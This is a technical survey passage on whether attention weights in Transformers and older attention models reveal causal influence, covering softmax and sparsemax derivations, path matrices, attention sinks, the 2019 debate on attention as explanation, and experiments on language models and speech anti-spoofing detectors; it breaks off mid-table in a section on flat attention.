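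Wang and colleagues read graphs from the attention weights and from a gradient-based score, which measures how the output responds to each input. The attention graphs were much more accurate in one-layer networks than in four-layer networks, and they agreed better with the gradient-based graphs. In four-layer networks, attention revealed little about the structure the network had learned. The researchers made this comparison for long delays, nonlinear dependences and graphs that change over time, and plotted the results without giving a number for the gap.

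When Wang and colleagues used the gradient-based score, depth improved accuracy for nonlinear dependences and long delays, so the deep networks had not simply failed to learn the graph. They attribute the contrast to the mixing of information between tokens, which makes the weights in deep networks a poor guide to the original variables.

The paper's exact figures are for the gradient-based score. In the basic setting, it found all the true arrows, and 91 per cent of the arrows it produced were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The theorem behind the title also concerns how predictions respond to inputs, and it applies to any model that predicts well enough. A convolutional network, which has no attention, performed about as well as the deep Transformer in many settings. Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to treat raw attention weights as causal explanations.

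Even the better score relies on the network having learned the right dependences. When ten variables were hidden from the network, the score still found all the true arrows, but the share of its arrows that were correct fell from 91 to 44 per cent. A network that cannot observe a cause can improve its predictions by using another variable correlated with it.

### What the successes have in common

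Studies by Nichani and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues compared attention with known graphs, and both found a match in shallow networks trained on data from sparse graphs. Sparse data are not enough, since Wang and colleagues' four-layer networks learned from the same kind of data and their attention revealed little about the graph. Using a shallow network as well does not guarantee a correct graph, since the ordinary two-layer Transformer's attention matched the graph for positions with a parent but put misleading weight on the first token for some positions without one.

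The independence tests are an exception to this pattern, because Rohekar and colleagues designed them for the last layer of deep networks. Their success with BERT is also different, because they produced shorter explanations rather than correct arrows. A fairer trial would apply the tests to the sequences of Nichani and colleagues or to simulated time series, where the true arrows are known.

Another condition, more important for physical scenes, is that the causal graph stays the same. Nichani and colleagues used one graph for all the sequences in a task, so the network could learn it once. Wang and colleagues also divided some of their time series into segments with different graphs. With a million samples, the F1 score of the gradient-based method was 0.79 for two graphs, 0.50 for five and 0.25 for ten. A label for the current segment helped the network learn from less data. A pushing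 scene provides something like that label, because the positions of the pusher and the block show whether they touch. But the scene's graph can change at every contact, and neither study tested whether attention weights follow a graph that depends on the state of the scene.

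## What a zero weight shows

Chuck and colleagues define causes by invariance, necessity and minimality. They connect a zero attention weight with invariance, arguing that an input with zero attention has no effect on the output, so the outcome stays the same when that input changes. This holds for a single attention layer if the weight is exactly zero and stays zero when the input changes. In a deeper network, a single zero weight is not enough to establish invariance. The result also applies only to the network's prediction, which may differ from what the real block would do.

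### Two routes through one layer

Suppose that only the obstacle's token changes, and let $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$ be the output at the token that predicts the block's next position. Let $s_j$ be the obstacle's score (the scaled dot product that goes into the softmax), $a_j$ its weight and $v_j$ its value vector. The obstacle can affect the output in two ways. Its value vector contributes the term $a_j v_j$ to the sum. Its key determines its score, and a change in that score shifts every weight because the softmax divides by a total over all tokens.

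The derivatives of the softmax give the size of these shifts:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_i a_j \quad (i \neq j).$$

When the obstacle's score rises, its own weight grows and every other weight shrinks. Multiplying each change by the matching value vector and adding the results gives $a_j v_j - a_j \sum_i a_i v_i$, which is $a_j(v_j - o)$. A small change to the obstacle's value vector and score therefore changes the output by

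$$do = a_j\, dv_j + a_j (v_j - o)\, ds_j .$$

Both terms contain the factor $a_j$, so both are zero when the weight is zero. The earlier example had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, values of 4, 2 and 1, and an output of 3.24. Raising the third token's value by 0.1 increases the output by 0.009, and raising its score by 0.1 decreases the output by about 0.02. If a mask sets that token's weight to zero, neither change affects the output.

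The argument does not cover the block's own token, because that token's query affects the scores of all the tokens. The effect of changing the token is a sum of terms $a_i(v_i - o)\,ds_i$ over every token, which can be large even if the token's own weight is zero. A zero on the diagonal therefore doesn't show that the block's present position is irrelevant, even in a network without residual connections.

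*Contribution Weights* (2026) states that a vector with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing to a sum. A token with zero weight therefore can't affect the output through its value vector, but it can still do so through its key unless it is also left out of the softmax's denominator. SPARTAN, the model of physical scenes by Lei and colleagues, uses hard attention, which excludes some tokens with on-or-off gates. Their printed formula applies the gates only to the numerator. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) adapted these gates for game-playing agents in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, and their formula applies them to the denominator as well. The difference may be only a slip in notation, but a program that followed the SPARTAN formula as printed would let an excluded token's key change the weights of the other tokens.

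Suppose a gate blocks the third token in the example. If the gate applies only to the numerator, raising the token's score from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 3.15 to 2.00, although the token's weight stays zero. If the gate also applies to the denominator, the output is 3.46 at either score.

Some replacements for softmax need the same check. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) explains that in ReLU attention and sigmoid attention, one token's score cannot change another's weight. Softpick sets some weights to zero but keeps a denominator, so a zero weight rules out an effect only if the token's score does not affect that denominator.

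### Which states a zero covers

The derivatives concern small changes, but an exact zero can support a stronger conclusion. *EntmaxKV* (2026) studies entmax, a family of softmax replacements that give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. It proves that removing all zero-weight tokens leaves the output unchanged. With softmax, removing any token changes the weights of the others.

Zero weights let us compare distant states. Suppose a one-layer network gives the obstacle zero weight in every head when it stands at 20, and again when it stands at 80. In both cases, the network predicts the same thing for the block as it would with no obstacle, so the two predictions must be equal, even if the obstacle would receive some weight at a position in between. A derivative cannot establish this because it only describes the prediction's behavior near one state. Chuck and colleagues therefore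 say that derivatives show local invariance, while attention shows a more general kind.

The conclusion still fails for any position at which the obstacle receives weight. Sparsemax, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced, shows how this happens. It is the member of the entmax family with the simplest formula:

$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the block has a score of 1.2, the pusher 1.0 and the distant obstacle 0. Then $\tau$ is 0.6, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The obstacle's score can take any value up to 0.6 without changing the output. Now move the obstacle to 51, directly in the block's way, and suppose its score rises to 0.9. The new $\tau$ is 0.7, and the weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

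A zero weight on the obstacle at 20 therefore establishes only that the prediction doesn't change as the obstacle moves among positions where the weight stays zero. Invariance across all positions would require a zero weight at every one. A correct model shouldn't have that property, since it would predict that the pusher can drive the block through the obstacle. The weight at one position doesn't show where else the weight is zero, but a researcher can run the network with the obstacle at many positions and record where attention to it begins.

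Moving other objects can also make a zero weight positive, because in sparsemax $\tau$ depends on all the scores. If the block's score falls to 0.5 and the pusher's to 0.3, the obstacle receives a weight of about 0.07 while its own score is still 0. Horsch and colleagues point out that gates behave differently. In the first layer, the gate between two tokens depends only on those two tokens, so moving the target cannot open the gate between the block and the obstacle. In later layers it can, because the tokens may carry information about other objects.

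SPARTAN opens each gate at random, with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the dot product between query and key. This probability is never zero. For a dot product of −4, it is 0.018, so the gate opens in about one run out of 56. A zero in one run shows that the obstacle had no effect in that run. The average prediction over many runs can still depend on the obstacle, because moving it changes the probability that the gate opens.

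### Exact and approximate zeros

A plain softmax gives every token a nonzero weight, so the results for exact zeros don't apply to it directly. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) notes that a softmax can learn an exactly sparse pattern only if the gap between the scores of attended and unattended tokens grows without limit. In trained networks, the gap is finite. If two tokens' scores differ by 10, for example, the lower-scoring one still gets a weight of about 0.00005.

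Exact zeros therefore require a mask, hard attention or a sparse replacement for softmax. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) uses entmax for this reason, with a setting that ranges from softmax, which gives no zeros, to sparsemax and beyond. CoDA uses an ordinary softmax, so every zero it takes from attention is a small weight below the chosen threshold. Pitis and colleagues added no sparsity penalty to their Transformer because they found that the softmax concentrated the weights enough without one.

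A small weight can still limit an input's effect. The formula for $do$ shows that the effect of a small change is at most $a_j$ times a factor that depends on the value vectors and on how strongly the score responds. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, observe that normalization layers keep the tokens entering an attention layer within a size set by the network's parameters. In a network with such layers, that factor has an upper limit, so a weight close enough to zero guarantees a small local effect, though how close it must be differs between networks.

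The size of the value vector is the main difficulty. Removing a token from a softmax and rescaling the other weights changes the output by

$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j),$$

so a low weight does not ensure a small change if $v_j$ is far from the output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20. Their product has length 2, twice the contribution of a vector of length 1 that receives all the attention. The paper also shows that tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors in practice. With a weight of 0.04, which is below CoDA's threshold for Spriteworld, a vector of length 25 would contribute as much as a vector of length 1 with full weight.

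Larger changes to the input can also make a near-zero weight much larger, because the softmax depends exponentially on the scores. If a token has a weight of 0.001 and its score rises by 5 while the others stay the same, its weight becomes 0.13. A near-zero weight therefore limits the effect of small changes, but this limit weakens as the input moves further from its original value, and there is no definite set of states over which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same.

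### Every path has to be closed

The path matrix extends the one-layer result to deeper networks, as long as it includes the identity for residual connections. Let $G_\ell$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever some head in layer $\ell$ gives one token a nonzero weight on another, and a 0 elsewhere. Rows again receive information and columns supply it. The product

$$P = (G_L + I)\cdots(G_2 + I)(G_1 + I)$$

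then counts the paths from each input token to each output token.

If $P_{ij} = 0$, a small change to input $j$ has no effect on output $i$, provided that the zero weights stay zero. To prove this, let $J^\ell_{im}$ be the derivative of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ with respect to token $m$ before it. For two different tokens, this derivative is zero if every head gives $m$ zero weight, by the one-layer result. Feed-forward networks process each token separately, and so do the usual normalization layers, as Castin and colleagues describe, so neither creates another route. Hence $J^\ell_{im} = 0$ wherever $G_\ell + I$ has a zero. For two layers, the chain rule and the path matrix give

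$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}_i}{\partial\,\text{input}_j} = \sum_m J^2_{im} J^1_{mj}, \qquad P_{ij} = \sum_m (G_2+I)_{im}(G_1+I)_{mj}.$$

No term in the sum for $P_{ij}$ is negative, so the terms cannot cancel. If the sum is zero, every term contains a zero factor. Each matching term on the left then contains a zero derivative, so the whole effect is zero. The same argument holds with more layers, because they only make the products longer.

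Leaving out the identity breaks the proof. Suppose that in layer 1 the block draws only on the obstacle, while the other two objects draw only on themselves. In layer 2 the block draws only on the pusher. With rows and columns in the order pusher, block and obstacle,

$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

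The block's row in the plain product $G_2G_1$ is (1, 0, 0), which seems to show that the obstacle has no effect. Adding the identity to each matrix to account for the residual connection changes the row to (2, 1, 1). The block's token receives information about the obstacle in layer 1, and the residual connection carries it past layer 2.

In an ordinary softmax network, every entry of each $G_\ell$ is 1. With five tokens and two layers, there are seven paths between any two different tokens, so the path matrix cannot rule out influence between any of them.

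Other components can add routes that a graph leaves out. *InfluenceField* (2026) describes a model of changing scenes that passes information along a gated influence graph, then mixes the result with the output of a separate attention branch, which preserves context from beyond the sparse graph. Even if the graph had an exact zero between two locations, one could still affect the other through the attention branch. A proof that no path exists must account for every component that moves information between tokens.

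A pair of zeros in distant states also supports less in a network with several layers than in one with a single layer. Suppose the obstacle is at 20. In layer 1 the pusher's token gives the obstacle zero weight, in layer 2 the block's token attends to the pusher, and the network predicts that the block will reach 52. If the obstacle is instead between the pusher and the block, the pusher's token attends to it in layer 1 and encodes that the pusher will stop. In layer 2 the block's token then gives the pusher zero weight, and the network predicts that the block will stay at 50. Neither state has a path of nonzero weights from the obstacle to the block, yet moving the obstacle changes the prediction, because its position determines which of the two weights is zero.

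The proof is still correct, because in each state a small movement of the obstacle has no effect. But the two zeros belong to separate sets of states, like the two rooms with different floors in Pitis and colleagues' example. For their experiments, they assume that a zero in the graph identifies a single such set, and they leave the exceptions to future work.

### From the network to the world

Even if a network has no path from the obstacle to the block, the obstacle may still matter, because the network may have failed to learn its effect. Collisions are rare in many scenes, so a model that ignores them can have a low average error. Pitis and colleagues found this with several attention-free models fitted to Spriteworld. The models predicted the next state fairly accurately but handled collisions poorly when their predictions were fed back in to generate longer sequences. The shapes often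 came to rest at fixed points after a few steps.

They had a similar problem with an alternative to their Transformer, a mixture of small networks trained with a sparsity penalty. Its graphs omitted the effect of the agent's action on the shapes and were unreliable about collisions. A penalty can also remove too many connections in a Transformer. Lei and colleagues report that if the penalty on connections is too strong, SPARTAN ends up with none at all, so the network contains no influences between objects, whatever happens in the scene.

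Sometimes the designer sets the weight to zero. In their traffic experiments, Lei and colleagues tested a Transformer in which each token could draw only on its nearest neighbors, so every token outside that group had a weight of zero. But a vehicle far ahead can affect how a driver behaves. Its zero weight comes from the mask, so it is not evidence that the network found the vehicle unimportant.

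A network can also give a real cause zero weight if another variable always matches it. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) argues that attention to a variable cannot reduce the prediction error if the variable adds no information beyond the others, so some of the best possible solutions give such variables negligible weight. The paper applies this argument to objects that have no influence, but the argument also holds for a redundant cause. For example, if a colored marker with its own token sits on top of the pusher, the network can use the marker and give the pusher a weight of zero.

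Training on interventions can remove this ambiguity. *InfluenceField* states that its attention formula gains causal meaning only through training on the results of interventions. In the example, someone could move the marker from the pusher to another place before a push. A network that relied on the marker would then mispredict where the block goes, and further training on such cases would lead it to use the pusher's token instead.

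## What a nonzero weight leaves open

A zero weight can show invariance, but a weight of 0.3 on the distant obstacle doesn't show that some change to the obstacle would have changed the prediction for the block. A small change to token $j$ changes the attention output by $do = a_j\, dv_j + a_j (v_j - o)\, ds_j$, where $dv_j$ and $ds_j$ are the changes in the token's value vector and score. Even when $a_j$ is positive, both of these changes can be zero, or the two terms can cancel. Later layers can also discard any change that remains.

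### Weight without effect

Suppose the block's token gives a weight of 0.4 to itself, 0.3 to the pusher and 0.3 to the obstacle, and their value vectors are the single numbers 4, 2 and 0. The output is 2.2, and the obstacle adds nothing to the sum. If the learned matrices discard the obstacle's position, its key and value are the same wherever it is. The obstacle then keeps its weight of 0.3 in every state and never affects the prediction.

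A token whose value vector is near zero can still affect the output. If moving the obstacle raises its score by 1, its weight rises to 0.54, the other two weights shrink, and the output falls to 1.45. Deleting the obstacle's token changes the output to 3.14, because the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. An experimenter who deletes the token would therefore find a large effect even if the obstacle's position made no difference.

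Contributions from different heads can also cancel. Suppose one head gives the obstacle a fixed weight of 0.5 and uses its position as the value, while another gives it a fixed weight of 0.25 and uses minus twice its position. The heads contribute 10 and −10 when the obstacle is at 20, and 40 and −40 when it is at 80. Both weights are far above CoDA's thresholds, yet the sum of the two outputs does not depend on the obstacle. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation is enough to make a large weight misleading.

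Later layers might not use the information that attention passes to them. Suppose the pusher's value vector is (3, 0) with a weight of 0.4, and the obstacle's is (0, 5) with a weight of 0.6. The output is (1.2, 3). If the next layer uses only the first entry, changing the obstacle's value vector to (0, 50) would not change the prediction, even though the obstacle has the larger weight.

A later layer might instead use the obstacle's position only to check for contact. The network then needs that position in every state, so it may attend to the obstacle even when a collision is not close. The obstacle passes the test of necessity, but any distant obstacle would pass it just as easily. Across the states in which the obstacle is out of the way, its position does not change the prediction, so Chuck and colleagues would not count the obstacle as a cause. A reader cannot distinguish this case from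 a real collision from the weight alone.

### Attention sinks

The weights in a row must add up to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to pass on. The head can still pass on very little by giving most of its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero. In the pushing scene, the target could serve as this token because it never affects the block. If the target had a weight of 0.95 in such a head, someone reading the weights would mistake it for the main cause of the block's movement.

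Language models similarly give a disproportionate share of attention to the first tokens of a text, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens mean. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across a sink while measuring how attention, averaged over all heads and layers, falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight 95 tokens back was 13 per cent of the weight five tokens back. At exactly 100 tokens, where their sampling could land on the first token of the text, it was 3.7 times the weight five tokens back. For OPT-1.3B, the corresponding figures were 19 per cent and 2.6 times. Dangal and Shakya attributed the jump to the sink and left that distance out of their analysis.

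In the ordinary Transformer that Nichani and colleagues trained, some positions without a parent appeared to put their weight on the first token, and a sink may explain this too.

A sink can affect the output by keeping weight away from the other tokens, even if its content doesn't matter at all. If it holds 95 per cent of the weight, deleting it and rescaling the rest makes every other weight 20 times larger. Deleting a sink may therefore change the output even when changing its content does not.

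### Different weights with the same output

Different weights can also produce the same output. With value vectors of 4, 2 and 1, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gave an output of 3.24. Weights of 0.747, 0 and 0.253 give the same output, so the second token could have had about a quarter of the attention or none.

Suppose there are *N* tokens and each value vector has *d* entries. A second set of weights must satisfy *d* equations to reproduce the output and one more to add up to 1. If *N* is greater than *d* + 1 and all the original weights are positive, infinitely many other sets of weights give the same output. A dispute over text classifiers that began in 2019 was mainly about whether the existence of these other sets discredits the one the network computed.

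### The case against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most of these networks used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction.

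Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out importance, which measures how much the prediction changes when the word is missing. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no correspondence. The table shows the average τ for some of their tasks. For the classification tasks, it covers the class coded as 1.

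| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

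The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its weights agreed with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suggest that the LSTM causes the weaker agreement, because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text. A heatmap then shows the weight over one word, even though the vector that received the weight may mostly reflect other words.

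Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and random differences in how two methods rank them could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings include the same irrelevant words and still agreed better with each other than with the attention weights on nearly every task. They leave open whether the methods agree on the few most important words.

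Their other experiments changed the weights themselves. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even where one word had originally had a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The weights they found often differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but alternative weights that emphasized "was" gave practically the same prediction.

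The diabetes task was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those records identify diabetes almost by themselves, so the network has to attend to them.

Of these experiments, only the leave-one-out comparison directly tests whether a word is necessary for the prediction, because it removes the word from the input. Shuffling the weights shows that the prediction did not require those particular weights, but a heavily weighted word may still have influenced it. If "waste" has already affected all the hidden states, any set of weights will pass on its influence, and removing the word could still change the prediction.

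### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, regardless of which words shaped those inputs. Their networks classified reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others, and ran the final layer again.

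Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close in size. This is evidence that attention weights carry some information about influence. But in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the network's decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these networks usually attended to ten or fewer sentences.

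One likely reason is that removing a token has little effect if its value vector resembles the others. If a sentence has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 3.1, and the rest average 3.0, removing it changes the output only from 3.05 to 3.0. The values could easily be this similar in a review that complains in every sentence.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time, from largest to smallest, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They also ranked the same items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 networks whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

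Here too, the results depended on the encoder. In networks with a recurrent encoder, the decision often didn't change until a large share of the items had been removed. It changed much sooner in networks that mixed only neighboring words, and sooner still in those with no mixing. Without mixing, ranking items by attention worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that attention graphs were more accurate in their shallow Transformers than in their deep ones.

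### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from alternative weights. Their main point is that the learned weights can be an explanation without being the only one ("Existence does not Entail Exclusivity"). If a review calls a film both awful and boring, someone who points to "awful" correctly explains why it is negative, even though "boring" would explain it equally well.

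They also argued that Jain and Wallace had made alternative weights far too easy to find. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust but only the predicted probability to keep fixed. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text. In a real network, one set of trained parameters computes the weights for all texts, and the rest of the network learns to work with those weights. Finding suitable weights for one review at a time doesn't show that any network would produce them.

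Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this, granting that an alternative set of weights might be a plausible explanation and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce it. But they thought a network with several good explanations should highlight all of them. Whether an explanation needs to include them all depends on its purpose. One influential word is enough for a partial explanation, but a causal graph that includes "awful" and omits "boring" is incomplete.

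To find out whether a coherent alternative exists, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On all four datasets they used, the new network classified about as well as the original, and its weights differed substantially, with an average difference between 0.41 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. So the original claim holds in a weaker form. Equally accurate networks can have very different weights, though not as different as the separate searches had suggested.

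They also measured how much the weights vary without such pressure, by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were quite stable for SST, but for diabetes they varied so much on records without the disease that the alternatives Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable. Two news datasets had already been excluded because a network with equal weights did nearly as well on them.

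Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest evidence comes from testing the weights in another network. They trained a simple network that processes each word without context and combines the results using weights supplied from outside it. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should improve this network's predictions too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
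|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with those it learned itself. On the two sentiment tasks, it performed worse with the deliberately different weights than with equal ones. Yet a network trained to diverge with the same setting scored 0.905 on IMDb when it used its own weights. Presumably its LSTM had moved the relevant information to the positions it attended to, which the simple network could not do. Anemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a few telling words that are hard to avoid.

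Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are good evidence against the claim that learned weights are arbitrary. The weights contain information about which words matter for the task, and ordinary training doesn't seem to produce the misleading alternatives by accident. But the guide test measures whether the weighted words help to predict the label. A word can help without having changed the original network's output, so the test doesn't show that the word was necessary for that output either. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their results should make people hesitate to look to attention for one true account of a model's reasoning.

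In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) doubted that much can be concluded from the trained alternative. A network that has to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, will probably rely on similar patterns in the data, which limits how different it can become. And without knowing which words are relevant, nobody can tell whether a very different set of weights is misleading or another good explanation. They attributed the problem to the loose connection between a word and its hidden state, and proposed training methods that keep the two similar. They also argued that a prediction sensitive to changes in the weights is easier to interpret, because fewer alternatives remain.

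### Weights have no sign

A word can have a large influence on a prediction and still make it less likely. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage". The network classifies the review as negative, even though "good service" makes that classification less likely. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against the prediction.

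Liu and colleagues removed the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the network became less confident in its prediction, as it should if that input had supported the prediction. Confidence rose instead in 31 per cent of cases for Yelp reviews, 28 per cent for news articles and 40 per cent for questions about images. They also tested a correction from Kobayashi and colleagues, who multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. This accounts for value vectors near zero, but the corrected weights still have no sign to show whether an input raises or lowers confidence, and they did about as badly on this test as the raw ones.

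Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the failures to 2, 3 and 6 per cent. Using only the sign of the gradient reduced them to 16, 18 and 27 per cent, so the sign accounts for much but not all of the improvement. Failures became more common as the researchers added layers.

An input that suppresses a prediction still satisfies necessity, so a causal graph without signs is correct to include it. But someone who reads a heatmap as a list of reasons for the prediction will mistake that input for one of them.

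### Moving attention in language models

The 2019 dispute concerned small recurrent classifiers. Dangal and Shakya tested language models by changing the attention weights while the models ran. They focused on function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), which might relay information across a sentence. They added a constant of up to 2 to each function token's score before every softmax. If attention to these tokens limits how well a model uses earlier context, increasing that attention should help.

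With the largest constant, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24 per cent. The effects on the models' use of context were as follows:

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | no significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at long ones |
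| LLaMA-3.2-3B | up to 5 points worse, in only two runs |

For OPT, the gains and losses added up to about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they get.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The average weight rose only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while most of the missing improvement is at distances of 40 to 90. They acknowledge that an attention sink could have absorbed the extra attention at those longer distances. The test also raises attention to a whole category of tokens in every head at once, so it may have helped some heads and disrupted others.

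Dangal and Shakya also asked whether a model whose attention falls faster with distance is worse at retrieving facts. At 80 tokens, OPT ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 58.5 per cent for LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA's attention also fell faster, so this is the result one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. A better argument for their view is that both models retrieved facts more accurately at longer distances, where attention was lower. But the spacing between the facts also changed, which weakens that comparison.

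Two other experiments compared attention with behavior without changing the weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a language model that was told not to use a certain word. Among the cases where most failures occur, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention on a malfunctioning model, with 36 matched cases. The intervention that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behavior, and the only effective one received less. Both experiments averaged over heads, which could have hidden a single head that made the difference.

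### Spoofed speech

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) tests the connection between weight and effect more directly. Won's detector is designed to catch synthetic speech and replayed recordings, two kinds of fraud that threaten banks and other services that identify people by voice. It combines WavLM, a large pretrained speech network, with measurements chosen by hand, such as irregularities in the voice and the frequency response of the recording equipment. Six groups of these measurements attend to 13 layers of WavLM, so each attention weight shows how much one group draws on one layer.

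Won removed the layers from the attention step one at a time and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. If the weights reflect influence, removing a more heavily weighted layer should raise the error rate more. It tended to for replayed recordings, where the rank correlation between a layer's weight and the rise in error was 0.62 (*p* = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which with only 13 layers is indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.35).

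A second intervention suggests why. Won removed the output of the attention step, leaving the classifier with only the average of the WavLM layers. For replayed recordings, the error rate rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent, so the classifier had been using what attention delivered. For synthetic speech, it fell from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent. The WavLM layers apparently already contained the evidence the classifier needed, and the information that attention passed on mostly made the result worse.

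Removing one layer at a time understates how much the detector relied on each layer, because neighboring layers contain much of the same information and can partly make up for the missing one. Won notes that this makes the replay result more convincing but leaves the result for synthetic speech ambiguous, since the test may have been too weak to find a real connection. The experiment also covers only one detector and one speech network.

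The stability of the attention weights did not reveal the difference. When Won recalculated the average weights from random resamples of the recordings, their ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.99 between resamples. The weights were as stable for synthetic speech, where they showed no connection with influence, as for replayed recordings.

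## Flat attention and why no threshold then works

A head with flat attention gives all *N* inputs a weight of about 1/*N*, so the weights don't distinguish between them. In the pushing task with five inputs, each would get 0.2. Any threshold below 0.2 selects all five as causes of the block's next position, and any threshold of 0.2 or more selects none. Both results are wrong for a free push, where the true causes are the action, the pusher and the block.

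### Equal weights on an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a score separates causes from non-causes. For each possible threshold, it plots the share of causes selected (the true positive rate) against the share of non-causes selected (the false positive rate). If a score ranks every cause above every non-cause, the curve passes through the corner where the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen cause scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cause, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

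When all five weights are equal, a threshold selects either every input or none, so the ROC curve has only two points. Selecting every input makes the true and false positive rates both 1, and selecting none makes them both 0. The line between these points is the diagonal, and the area under it is 0.5. Randomly naming each input a cause with a fixed probability *p* gives a point on the same line without a network, because on average it selects a share *p* of the causes and the same share of the non-causes.

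In a trained network the weights will differ slightly. An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so even tiny differences would be enough if they consistently put the causes first. But they may also be noise. Suppose two training runs on the same data give these weights in the same free push:

| | Action | Pusher | Block | Obstacle | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
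| Run 2 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.198 |

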